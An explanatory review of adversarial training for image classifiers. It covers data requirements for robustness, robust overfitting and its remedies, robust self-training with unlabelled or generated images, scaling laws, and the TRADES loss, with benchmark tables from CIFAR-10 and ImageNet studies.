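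The task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d features, and feature i equals yθᵢ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The vector θ is unknown to the learner and has length √d, so a typical θᵢ has a size of about 1. The noise is much larger, with σ equal to a small constant c times $d^{1/4}$.

One labelled example (x, y) is enough for high clean accuracy. The learner sets w = yx, which is θ plus noise, and classifies a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. For an input of class +1, the useful part of w·x′ is θ·θ = d. The largest random part is the dot product of the noise in w and the noise in x′. Its terms have random signs and largely cancel, which leaves a standard deviation of σ²√d = c²d. If c is small enough, this is much smaller than d, so the sign is usually correct.

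Under attack, the noise adds up instead of cancelling. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every feature by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, for a total drop of ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. With a single training example, most of each |wᵢ| is noise, so the drop is about 0.8εσd, which grows as $d^{5/4}$, faster than the useful part. Averaging n examples divides both the noise in w and the drop by √n. The useful part exceeds the drop once n is larger than about 0.64ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

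Suppose that d is 3,072, as for a CIFAR image, every θᵢ is +1 or −1, σ is 4.8 and ε is 0.25. The averaging classifier then typically scores as follows:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | about 52% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The square root of 3,072 is about 55, but this is a growth factor, not a number of images. It has to be multiplied by ε², here 1/16, and by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Once d is large, a hundred times as many features require about ten times as many examples.

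Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning method can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust accuracy of any method is at most about one half. With so few examples, every coordinate of the best estimate of θ is smaller than ε in magnitude. The attacker can therefore subtract this estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, making the two classes indistinguishable based on the training data.

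In the numerical example, a classifier that used the true θ would almost always be right, with or without the attack. The distribution therefore doesn't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and the whole loss of robustness comes from limited data.

Classifying photographs may be easier than this task. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may contain less noise and that a learner can start with useful assumptions about images, whereas their bound is for methods that must cope with nearly any θ. They also analysed a version with features of +1 or −1, where a single training example is again enough if each feature is rounded, as in Nakkiran's example. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, a fixed layer that did something similar greatly reduced the number of images needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

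Their experiments still suggest that robustness requires more data. They trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and kept the best result at each size. On all three datasets, the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

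### Robust accuracy can fall during training

Standard training rarely suffers from running too long, so researchers usually continue until the training loss stops falling. Rice and colleagues found that running adversarial training too long can reduce robustness on test data. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% soon after the first cut and then declined to 48.6%.

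The same happened on every dataset they tried. In this table, "best" is the checkpoint (saved copy of the network) with the highest robust test accuracy, and "final" is the average of the last five epochs, all under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset and budget | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
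| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so anyone who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. Under ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy on these datasets fell by between 1.2 points (SVHN) and 5.7 points (CIFAR-100). On ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues continued training a published model, accuracy varied widely between epochs, and clean accuracy fell too.

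The choice of checkpoint mattered as much as several years of work on algorithms. TRADES had reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance on plain adversarial training. With the same type of network and the same attack, the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training reached 57.7%. The published TRADES code stopped one epoch after its first learning-rate cut, close to the peak. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Both peak figures come from checkpoints chosen on the test set, which inflates the results for both methods.

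Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the decline and produced a lower peak. Wider networks scored higher at both the best and final checkpoints, but the gap between those checkpoints remained. Having a network too large for its data therefore does not fully explain robust overfitting.

### Competing explanations

Some researchers trace robust overfitting to particular training examples. A network can fit a mislabelled or very unusual image only by memorising it, which may cause errors on new images. Adversarial training can create mislabelled examples by perturbing correctly labelled photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues' study with human labellers suggests that some perturbed images no longer match their original labels.

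A simple inequality from More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, shows why fitting noisy labels must produce a gap. It uses squared error as the loss. Let s² be the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs cannot predict, R the clean training loss, L the steepest rate at which the model's output can change, and ρ the attack radius. Then

$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{robust training loss} \;\ge\; s^2 - \big(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\big)^2$$

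No model can have an expected test loss below s², and the bracket limits the training loss under attack. If s² is 0.1, R is 0.01 and Lρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.06. The inequality also holds without an attacker, so it cannot explain why adversarial training overfits so much more than standard training. To explain that difference, the perturbations would have to make the labels less reliable. More and colleagues also cite a direct test of whether certain examples cause the overfitting. Researchers identified the subsets of adversarial examples that drove it and changed the training to counteract them.

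Another explanation concerns the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights. This surface differs slightly between training images and new ones. If the training loss has a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise it steeply, the same weights may have a high loss on new images.

Adversarial training does make learning more sensitive to small changes in the weights, as Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, show for convex losses, which have no separate valleys. Imagine two training runs whose data differ in one example. In standard training with small enough steps, an update on a shared example cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. In adversarial training it can, because slightly different weights lead to different worst-case perturbations of the same input. For a single learner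 with N examples, T updates and a fixed learning rate μ, this gives

$$\text{expected gap in loss} \;\le\; 2aT\mu\left(b\,\varepsilon + \frac{a}{N}\right)$$

where a and b are constants that describe how smooth the loss is. The bound grows with the budget and with the length of training, and in experiments with logistic regression the gap did too. The term with ε does not shrink as N grows. That does not prove that the gap would survive unlimited data, since the formula is only an upper limit, and the loss of a deep network is not convex.

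More recently, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that robust overfitting occurs because a network first learns features shared by several classes and later drops them. Wheels, for example, help distinguish both cars and trucks from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. But they also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car, while the training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Once the loss is already low, the network can therefore lower it further by ignoring wheels.

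To test this, Wei and colleagues split each class score into contributions from the features in the network's last layer. They averaged these contributions over attacked test images of each class and calculated the similarity between the averages for every pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities measures how much the network relies on features shared between classes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this sum rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Standard training showed no such late decline.

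The size of the budget mattered as well. With a budget of 2/255, the best and final checkpoints hardly differed, either in robust accuracy or in shared features. Both differences grew as the budget rose to 8/255, but larger budgets reversed the trend:

| Training budget | Robust accuracy, best → final | Shared-feature score, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% → 42.5% | 25.6 → 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7% → 34.1% | 18.9 → 8.7 |
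| 16/255 | 31.3% → 28.1% | 17.5 → 8.4 |

Wei and colleagues suggest that very large perturbations prevent the network from learning many shared features, so it has fewer to lose.

These are correlations, and the score does not track robustness closely. At 8/255, the final network had a lower score than the network at epoch 10 but a higher robust accuracy (42.5% against 36.9%). The score also fell to 2.1 when one-step training collapsed. A loss of shared features could be a symptom of several kinds of failure.

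Wei and colleagues also prove, for a small three-class task, that minimising the worst-case loss eliminates shared features once ε passes a threshold, even though keeping them would raise robust accuracy. But the loss in that proof is averaged over the whole distribution, not a training sample, so the proof describes a mismatch between loss and accuracy like the one Robey and colleagues identified. Such a mismatch would hurt robust accuracy on training and test images alike. In robust overfitting, accuracy on the training images keeps rising, so memorisation must also contribute, as Wei and colleagues accept.

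The success of soft labels fits both explanations. In knowledge distillation, a second network supplies probabilities, such as 80% car and 15% truck, in place of a single correct answer. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%, and in their own experiment it largely preserved the shared features to the end of training. But soft labels would also help if the problem were that hard labels are wrong for some perturbed images.

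### Stopping early, averaging weights and perturbing them

Early stopping requires no change to the training algorithm. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the checkpoint that was most accurate on the attacked images. For a ResNet-18, this checkpoint had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set itself. For the wide network, the best checkpoint was 8.2 points more accurate than the final one under attack and half a point less accurate on clean images.

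When training ran to the end, none of the usual remedies for overfitting did better on its own than early stopping. Penalties on large weights left the ResNet-18 at 44.8% or 47.0%, depending on the type of penalty. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone.

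The analysis by Hosseini and colleagues suggests that larger budgets call for earlier stopping. Longer training lowers the error that remains on the training set roughly as 1/(μT), while the bound on the gap rises in proportion to μT(ε + 1/N). Leaving out constants, the sum is smallest when

$$\mu T \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + 1/N}}$$

As the number of examples grows, the best training time keeps increasing if there is no attacker, but levels off if the attacker has a fixed ε above zero.

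Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which is used for testing and takes no part in training. After each update, every weight in the copy becomes, for example, 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the current weight in the trained network. With these numbers, the copy mostly reflects the last thousand updates, or about two and a half epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. Averaging cancels fluctuations between updates and tends to place the copy nearer the middle of a low-loss region. An average over so few epochs cannot by itself undo a decline that lasts a hundred epochs, so weight averaging complements early stopping but does not replace it.

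Adversarial weight perturbation, which Luo and colleagues list among the methods that improve robustness, acts on the sharpness of the loss surface directly. It adds a second attacker, who changes the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta+v;\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

In each layer, the weight change v can be at most a small fixed fraction of the size of the weights. One training step first perturbs the images with PGD, then shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on those images. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights, removes the shift and applies the update to the original weights. A sharp minimum has a high loss at the shifted weights, so training moves towards flatter regions. The method needs about one extra forward and backward pass per step, which adds roughly 9% to the computation needed for training with ten-step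 PGD. Better results with this method would not prove that sharpness causes robust overfitting, because shifting the weights also makes it harder to memorise individual images.

Closing the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images does not by itself make a network robust. Luo and colleagues' method, which discourages the network from relying on misleading backgrounds, had a gap of only 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD. Its robust test accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.6%, little higher than that of methods with much larger gaps. If its robust training accuracy stayed the same, removing the rest of the gap would add less than three points. Most of the remaining errors are therefore of a kind that the network also makes on its training images, so better generalisation alone would not remove them.

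### Classes that were not used in training

So far, the training and test images have come from the same classes. Vision-language models can also classify images into classes that their users never trained them on. One such model, CLIP, learned from about 400 million pairs of images and texts. It converts an image and phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into vectors, then chooses the class whose phrase best matches the image. Prompt tuning adapts such a model with little computation by replacing the words around the class name with vectors learned from examples. Adversarial prompt tuning learns these vectors from attacked images.

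Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, tested this on 11 datasets. They tuned the prompts on half of the classes, using 16 images per class, and attacked the models with 100-step PGD at ε = 4/255. For comparison, they included TeCoA, an adversarially trained version of CLIP, without any tuning on these datasets. The average results were:

| Model | Clean, tuned classes | Robust, tuned classes | Clean, new classes | Robust, new classes |
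|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no prompt tuning | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% |
| Adversarial prompt tuning | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% |

Prompt tuning nearly doubled robust accuracy on the classes it used and reduced it by about a third on new classes, which were left out of tuning. The untuned model was slightly more robust on the new classes than on the others, so the new classes are not inherently harder. During tuning on one dataset of everyday objects, the loss under attack rose for the new classes but stayed stable for test images of the tuned classes. Robust overfitting, as Rice and colleagues define it, would have appeared on the tuned classes too.

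Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to shortcuts, features that resist attacks on the tuned classes but do not help identify others. The averages suggest a broader problem, because most of the lost robustness reflects a loss of ordinary accuracy on the new classes. Of the new-class images that each model classified correctly without an attack, the untuned model still classified about 38% correctly under attack, and the tuned model about 36%.

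Their remedy trains "decoy" prompts to pick up shortcuts and pushes the main prompt away from them, while keeping it close to the hand-written phrase. This raised robust accuracy on new classes to 15.7%, still just below the untuned model, and kept the gain on the tuned classes. Robust accuracy on new classes was 12.5% without the tie to the hand-written phrase and 13.2% without the push away from the decoys. A version that also tunes the image side of the model reached 17.8% on new classes and 28.5% on tuned ones, both better than the untuned model.

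## More data and larger models: how far the accuracy cost shrinks

More training data should reduce a loss of clean accuracy caused by a shortage of examples, but it should not remove a loss that the data distribution makes unavoidable. Early experiments found signs of both kinds of loss.

### Two experiments with opposite trends

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks with and without adversarial training on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet of different sizes, and compared their clean accuracy. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, clearly on MNIST and much less on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. As the training set grew, this benefit shrank and then reversed, and on the full datasets the standard networks had higher clean accuracy.

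Their explanation is that perturbed images act as data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images so that a network ignores irrelevant differences. This helps most when examples are scarce. Their theory of brittle features suggests why the benefit ends as the dataset grows. A small sample is too noisy to show which faint clues are useful, so a network that ignores them loses little accuracy. Given enough images, a standard network learns to use those clues, which an adversarially trained network cannot do.

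Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10. They trained on subsets ranging from one-fortieth of the training images to all of them, and the clean-accuracy penalty was largest for the smallest subsets. With the full training set and a budget of 1/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about half a point, from 94.63% to 94.15%.

The difference in perturbation budgets may explain the disagreement. Raghunathan and colleagues' network was too small to fit perturbations larger than 2/255, and they left half of each batch unperturbed, whereas Tsipras and colleagues usually trained their CIFAR-10 networks at 4/255. Raghunathan and colleagues also discuss a theoretical study by Min and colleagues from the same year. It found that when the attacker is weak, the accuracy penalty first grows with the sample size and then shrinks to nothing, but when the attacker is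 strong enough to change the true answer, the penalty remains even with unlimited data. The two experiments could therefore have measured different parts of the same curve, or different curves. Neither could show what happens with more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

### How a correct label can do harm

Training on perturbed images can make a model less accurate on clean ones, even when the perturbed images are labelled correctly. Raghunathan and colleagues explain why with an example small enough to work by hand, and the version below adds specific numbers.

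A learner predicts an output y from three inputs, a, b and c. The true rule is y = 2a + 5c, so b has no effect. The inputs are uncorrelated and average zero, but the average of a² is 1 and the average of b² is 10, so b varies much more than a. The learner sees one example, with a = 0, b = 0, c = 1 and y = 5. Many linear rules fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is y = 5c. Its mean squared error is the average of (2a)², which is 4.

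The learner then gets a second point, with a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and the correct output, 2. The coefficients of a and b must now add up to 2, and the smallest pair that does so is 1 and 1. The learner's new rule is y = a + b + 5c. It fits both points perfectly, but its mean squared error is 1 + 10 = 11.

The new point gave the learner correct information about the combined effect of a and b, but not about how to divide that effect between them. The preference for small coefficients divided it equally, although a mistake about b adds ten times as much error as the same mistake about a. If both inputs varied equally, the new point would have reduced the error from 4 to 2. One more point that separated a from b would give the learner the exact rule. The harm therefore depends on having too little data and on how the learner chooses among the rules that fit it, and it disappears as the data grow.

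A second example is closer to what happens with perturbed images. The true function is a staircase, and most of the data lie along a straight line through its steps. A smooth curve fitted to a few ordinary examples is close to that line and makes small errors. Perturbed copies of those examples have the same labels as the originals, so adding them forces the curve to be flat around each original. The smoothest curve that fits all these points stays flat beyond the last example while the staircase keeps climbing, so the learner gets the local shape right but misses the global trend.

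### Robust self-training

This account suggests a remedy, which is to keep the perturbed points but fill the gaps with the standard model's predictions. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, does this with unlabelled data. In the three-input example, the learner chooses from all the rules that fit both points the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the original rule, y = 5c. Because b varies widely across the unlabelled inputs, the learner now gives it only a small coefficient.

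| How the learner chooses | Rule | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One example, smallest coefficients | 5c | 4 |
| Two points, smallest coefficients | a + b + 5c | 11 |
| Two points, closest to the first rule on unlabelled data | 1.82a + 0.18b + 5c | 0.36 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear problems with noiseless labels, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than standard training, and its error under attack is no higher than its clean error. The proof assumes enough unlabelled data to know exactly how the inputs vary.

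For a neural network, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, with a loss that counts the clean and the perturbed version of every image.

Raghunathan and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web. They measured robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

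| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, with unlabelled images | Robust, with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.3% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding half a million unlabelled images improved both adversarial methods on both measures. The images gave the standard network no robustness but did make it more accurate, so each accuracy penalty is measured against the standard network in the same half of the table. The penalty fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for training against PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES, a reduction of about two-fifths in each case.

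One variant tests the explanation by training the network to give each unlabelled image and its perturbed version the same answer, without training it on the standard network's labels. Its clean accuracy was 83.2%, slightly below that of TRADES without any extra images. The recovery in accuracy therefore came from the standard network's labels, as the linear theory predicts.

The cost also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the image, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0% even without extra data. Robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

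### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

Later work replaced collected photographs with images made by diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into any number of new ones. The RobustBench tables of Croce and colleagues allow a comparison for two networks from the WideResNet family. The first number in each network's name is its depth and the second is its width. The larger network has 267 million weights. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

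| Extra training images | Year | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | – | 85.29% / 57.14% |
| Unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.69% / 59.53% | – |
| Unlabelled photographs, improved training | 2020 | 89.48% / 62.76% | 91.10% / 65.87% |
| Images from an early diffusion model | 2021 | 87.33% / 60.73% | 88.54% / 64.20% |
| More images from an early diffusion model | 2021 | 87.50% / 63.38% | 88.74% / 66.10% |
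| Images from a better diffusion model | 2023 | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.25% / 70.69% |

For the larger network, the best generated images from 2021 gave about the same robustness as real photographs but left clean accuracy more than two points lower. With images from a better generator, both clean and robust accuracy were higher than with photographs. Training recipes also changed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the images. For the same architecture, clean accuracy rose by eight points and robust accuracy by more than thirteen. On CIFAR-100, the larger network's clean accuracy rose from 60.86% without extra data to 75.22% with the 2023 images, and its robust accuracy rose from 30.03% to 42.66%.

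In these results, adding data beyond 50,000 images greatly raised the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks, which contradicts a simple extrapolation of the trend that Tsipras and colleagues found.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

To measure how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues made 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of weights N in the network from 6 million to 316 million, the number of generated images D from 5 million to 100 million, and the quality of those images. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when the statistics of generated and real images match exactly. Their seven image generators had FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. Every run used TRADES with ten-step PGD and showed the network almost every image only once, which leaves little room for robust overfitting.

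Their main formula predicts the test loss, a mixture of clean and adversarial loss:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. B and E both depend on the quality of the images, so adding more images cannot fully make up for poor quality. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the constants to runs with four of the generators, and the formula then predicted the results for two others well.

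As the computing budget grows, it is best to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate if the images are good, but to put most of the increase into the network with the worst images. The record holder at the time, the WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 in the table above, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network of 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the WideResNet-70-16, with almost the same clean accuracy (93.11% against 93.25%).

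Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used 500 million generated images and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, reached 93.27% and 71.7%. Compared with the 2023 record, the best network gained three points of robust accuracy but only 0.4 points of clean accuracy, partly because they kept fixed the TRADES setting that weighs robustness against clean accuracy.

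The formula predicts that robust accuracy would reach only about 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. The best network used a little over 10²¹ operations.

It is less certain that the plateau exists than the estimate of its height suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has no floor, to the lowest loss reached at each level of computation. At 10²⁵ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50 for one of the better generators, whereas the formula with a floor predicts that the loss with the same generator can never go below 0.56. Both curves fit the runs, which used far less computation than would be needed to tell them apart. The case for a plateau therefore rests partly on separate evidence from people.

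### Attacked images that people misread

The best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images, marked each answer as confident or not, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

The three people classified 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, about 25 percentage points less than for the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 90.46% by assuming that people would classify all of the other 7,371 images correctly. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

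They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers recognised the original class, or if one did so with confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had made the image look like another class. Leaving out all invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

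The human figure of 90.46% is suggestively close to the predicted plateau, but it could easily move by several points. There were few labellers, and they knew the purpose of the study. They also made mistakes on the original images, so the attack did not cause all of the shortfall. But the perturbations were aimed at the network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them more often. By the team's count, invalid images can explain at most 7 of the 26 points between the best network and a perfect robust score.

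Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary signs that training attacks create such images as well, a problem that more data would not correct.

### Larger models and data from the web

ImageNet shows the effect of network size more clearly, because 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models counted in *VanillaBench* use no extra data. Croce and colleagues' tables include four versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, all from one group. From the smallest to the largest, clean accuracy rises from 72.72% to 77.00%, and robust accuracy at 4/255 rises from 49.46% to 57.70%.

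*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) tested published models on 1,000 ImageNet images and got similar figures for another family of networks, the XCiT transformers. From the smallest of three XCiT networks, with 26 million weights, to the largest, with 104 million, robust accuracy rises from 43.1% to 49.6% and clean accuracy only from 74.5% to 75.8%. In both families, greater size improves robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Design can matter more than size. A ConvNeXt with 29 million weights beat an older WideResNet with 69 million by about three points on clean images and ten under attack.

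In the largest experiment, reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) adversarially trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion captioned images from the web. On ImageNet, the model beat the previous record for robust accuracy by 11.4 points in the ℓ∞ threat model, 14.2 in ℓ2 and 12.9 in ℓ1, where the limit applies to the sum of all changes. The best ℓ∞ scores in RobustBench's tables are just below 60%, so a gain of 11.4 points implies a score of around 71%. No change of method on ImageNet's own images has brought a comparable gain, which suggests that more data could still raise the usual ImageNet results substantially.

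Data alone, without an attacker in training, help much less. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published vision models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks were visible alterations such as coloured masks, pasted objects and image noise. They recorded how often an alteration turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

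$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

The largest dataset has about 18,000 times as many images as the smallest, but moving from one to the other lowers the predicted rate only from 36% to 23%. Even this drop overstates the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The most robust model was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of those used for its closest rivals. Extra data without adversarial training gives practically no protection against worst-case pixel changes, as Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment showed with its 0.3% result.

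More data also helps other robust training methods. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, networks with a built-in limit reliably reached higher guaranteed robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when they were trained on larger datasets. The need for data therefore seems to come from robust classification itself rather than from PGD or TRADES.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives an early result for text, using spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. It measures how much adversarial training each size needs before a strong attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. The computation required grows roughly as model size to the power 0.6, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much adversarial training. Original training on a fixed amount of text takes ten times as much computation for the larger model,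 so adversarial training takes less computation relative to original training as models grow. Training against a weaker attack did not reach the 10% target at any model size.

### What remains of the gap

The figures below compare the clean accuracy of robust and standard models. They come from the tables of Croce and colleagues, whose newest entries date from 2024. The exception is the comparison for the median ImageNet model, which is derived from figures in *VanillaBench*.

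| Robust model | Clean accuracy | Standard model | Clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, no extra data | 85.29% | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 9.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WideResNet-28-10 with generated images | 92.44% | the same architecture | 94.78% | 2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, most robust entry | 93.68% | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, most robust entry | 95.54% | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | none |
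| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ResNet-50 | 64.02% | the same architecture | 76.52% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, most robust entry | 78.62% | median standard model | about 85% | about 7 points |

On CIFAR-10, more data and larger models have closed most of the original accuracy gap between robust networks and a standard network of moderate size trained only on CIFAR-10. This comparison favours the robust networks, which had millions of extra images. With 500,000 unlabelled images, Raghunathan and colleagues' standard WideResNet-28-10 reached 96.4% accuracy, four points above the robust network with the same architecture. The best standard models of any kind are close to 100%, about six points above the leading robust model. A strict test would train the same network on the same generated images with and without adversarial training.

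The outcome also depends on the threat model. Against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, the most robust network classifies 84.97% of attacked images correctly and is more accurate on clean images than the standard one. *VanillaBench* compares another robust network with a standard one of similar design and finds that the robust one is 0.17 points more accurate on clean images, at 95.51%. Extra data can therefore outweigh any conflict between accuracy and robustness at this perturbation size. Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than standard ones when trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, which let the attacker do much more.

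Progress has been slower on ImageNet. Averaged over all the robust models in *VanillaBench*, clean accuracy is 9.5 points below the median standard model and 17.9 points below the best one, and a substantial gap remains between models with the same architecture. Small differences between the leading robust models mean little, because their reported scores vary by source. For example, one model has a robust accuracy of 62.12% in VanillaBench and 58.92% in RobustBench. Nearly all of these models were trained only on ImageNet, so their results don't show how large the gap would be with more data.

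The diffusion models that generated the extra images for the 2023 results were trained on CIFAR-10's own training images, so they added no new photographs. The information that raised clean accuracy from 85% to 93% was already in the original 50,000 images, but adversarial training had failed to extract it. Much of the apparent shortage of data was therefore a weakness of the training method, which a better model of the images could fix.

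## Training methods that balance clean and robust accuracy

Developers can change how adversarial training treats clean and attacked images without adding data. Some methods only shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy, while others aim to raise one without lowering the other. It is often hard to tell from published results which of the two a method has done.

### TRADES and the two parts of the error

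TRADES, the best known of these methods, builds on the split between images that a classifier gets wrong even without an attack and images that it gets right until they are perturbed. An image of the second kind must lie within ε of the boundary of the classifier's decision region. No image can be of both kinds, so the two error rates add up:

$$\text{error under attack} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

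The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its boundary.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which clean error and boundary error conflict. They divide a line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier with no clean error must follow the stripes, but an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε can move any of them into a stripe with the other label, so the boundary error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary error, but it is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

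Plain adversarial training minimises the loss on perturbed images and does not separate the two errors. TRADES gives each its own term. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *TRIX*, a variant that weights classes differently, write the TRADES loss as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where f(x) stands for the network's class probabilities. The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The second term therefore penalises the largest change in the output that a perturbation can cause, which pushes the boundary away from the image. The weight β sets the balance between the terms.

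In each training step, PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the output most. The search must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence is at its minimum at the original image and its gradient there is zero. Training then minimises both terms together.

The second term doesn't use the label, so TRADES can also be used with unlabelled images. But this term also stabilises the network's wrong answers. A later method, MART, uses the label in its main loss on attacked images and weights the divergence more heavily when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

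Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of about 8/255. The last column below is the difference between the two accuracies:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
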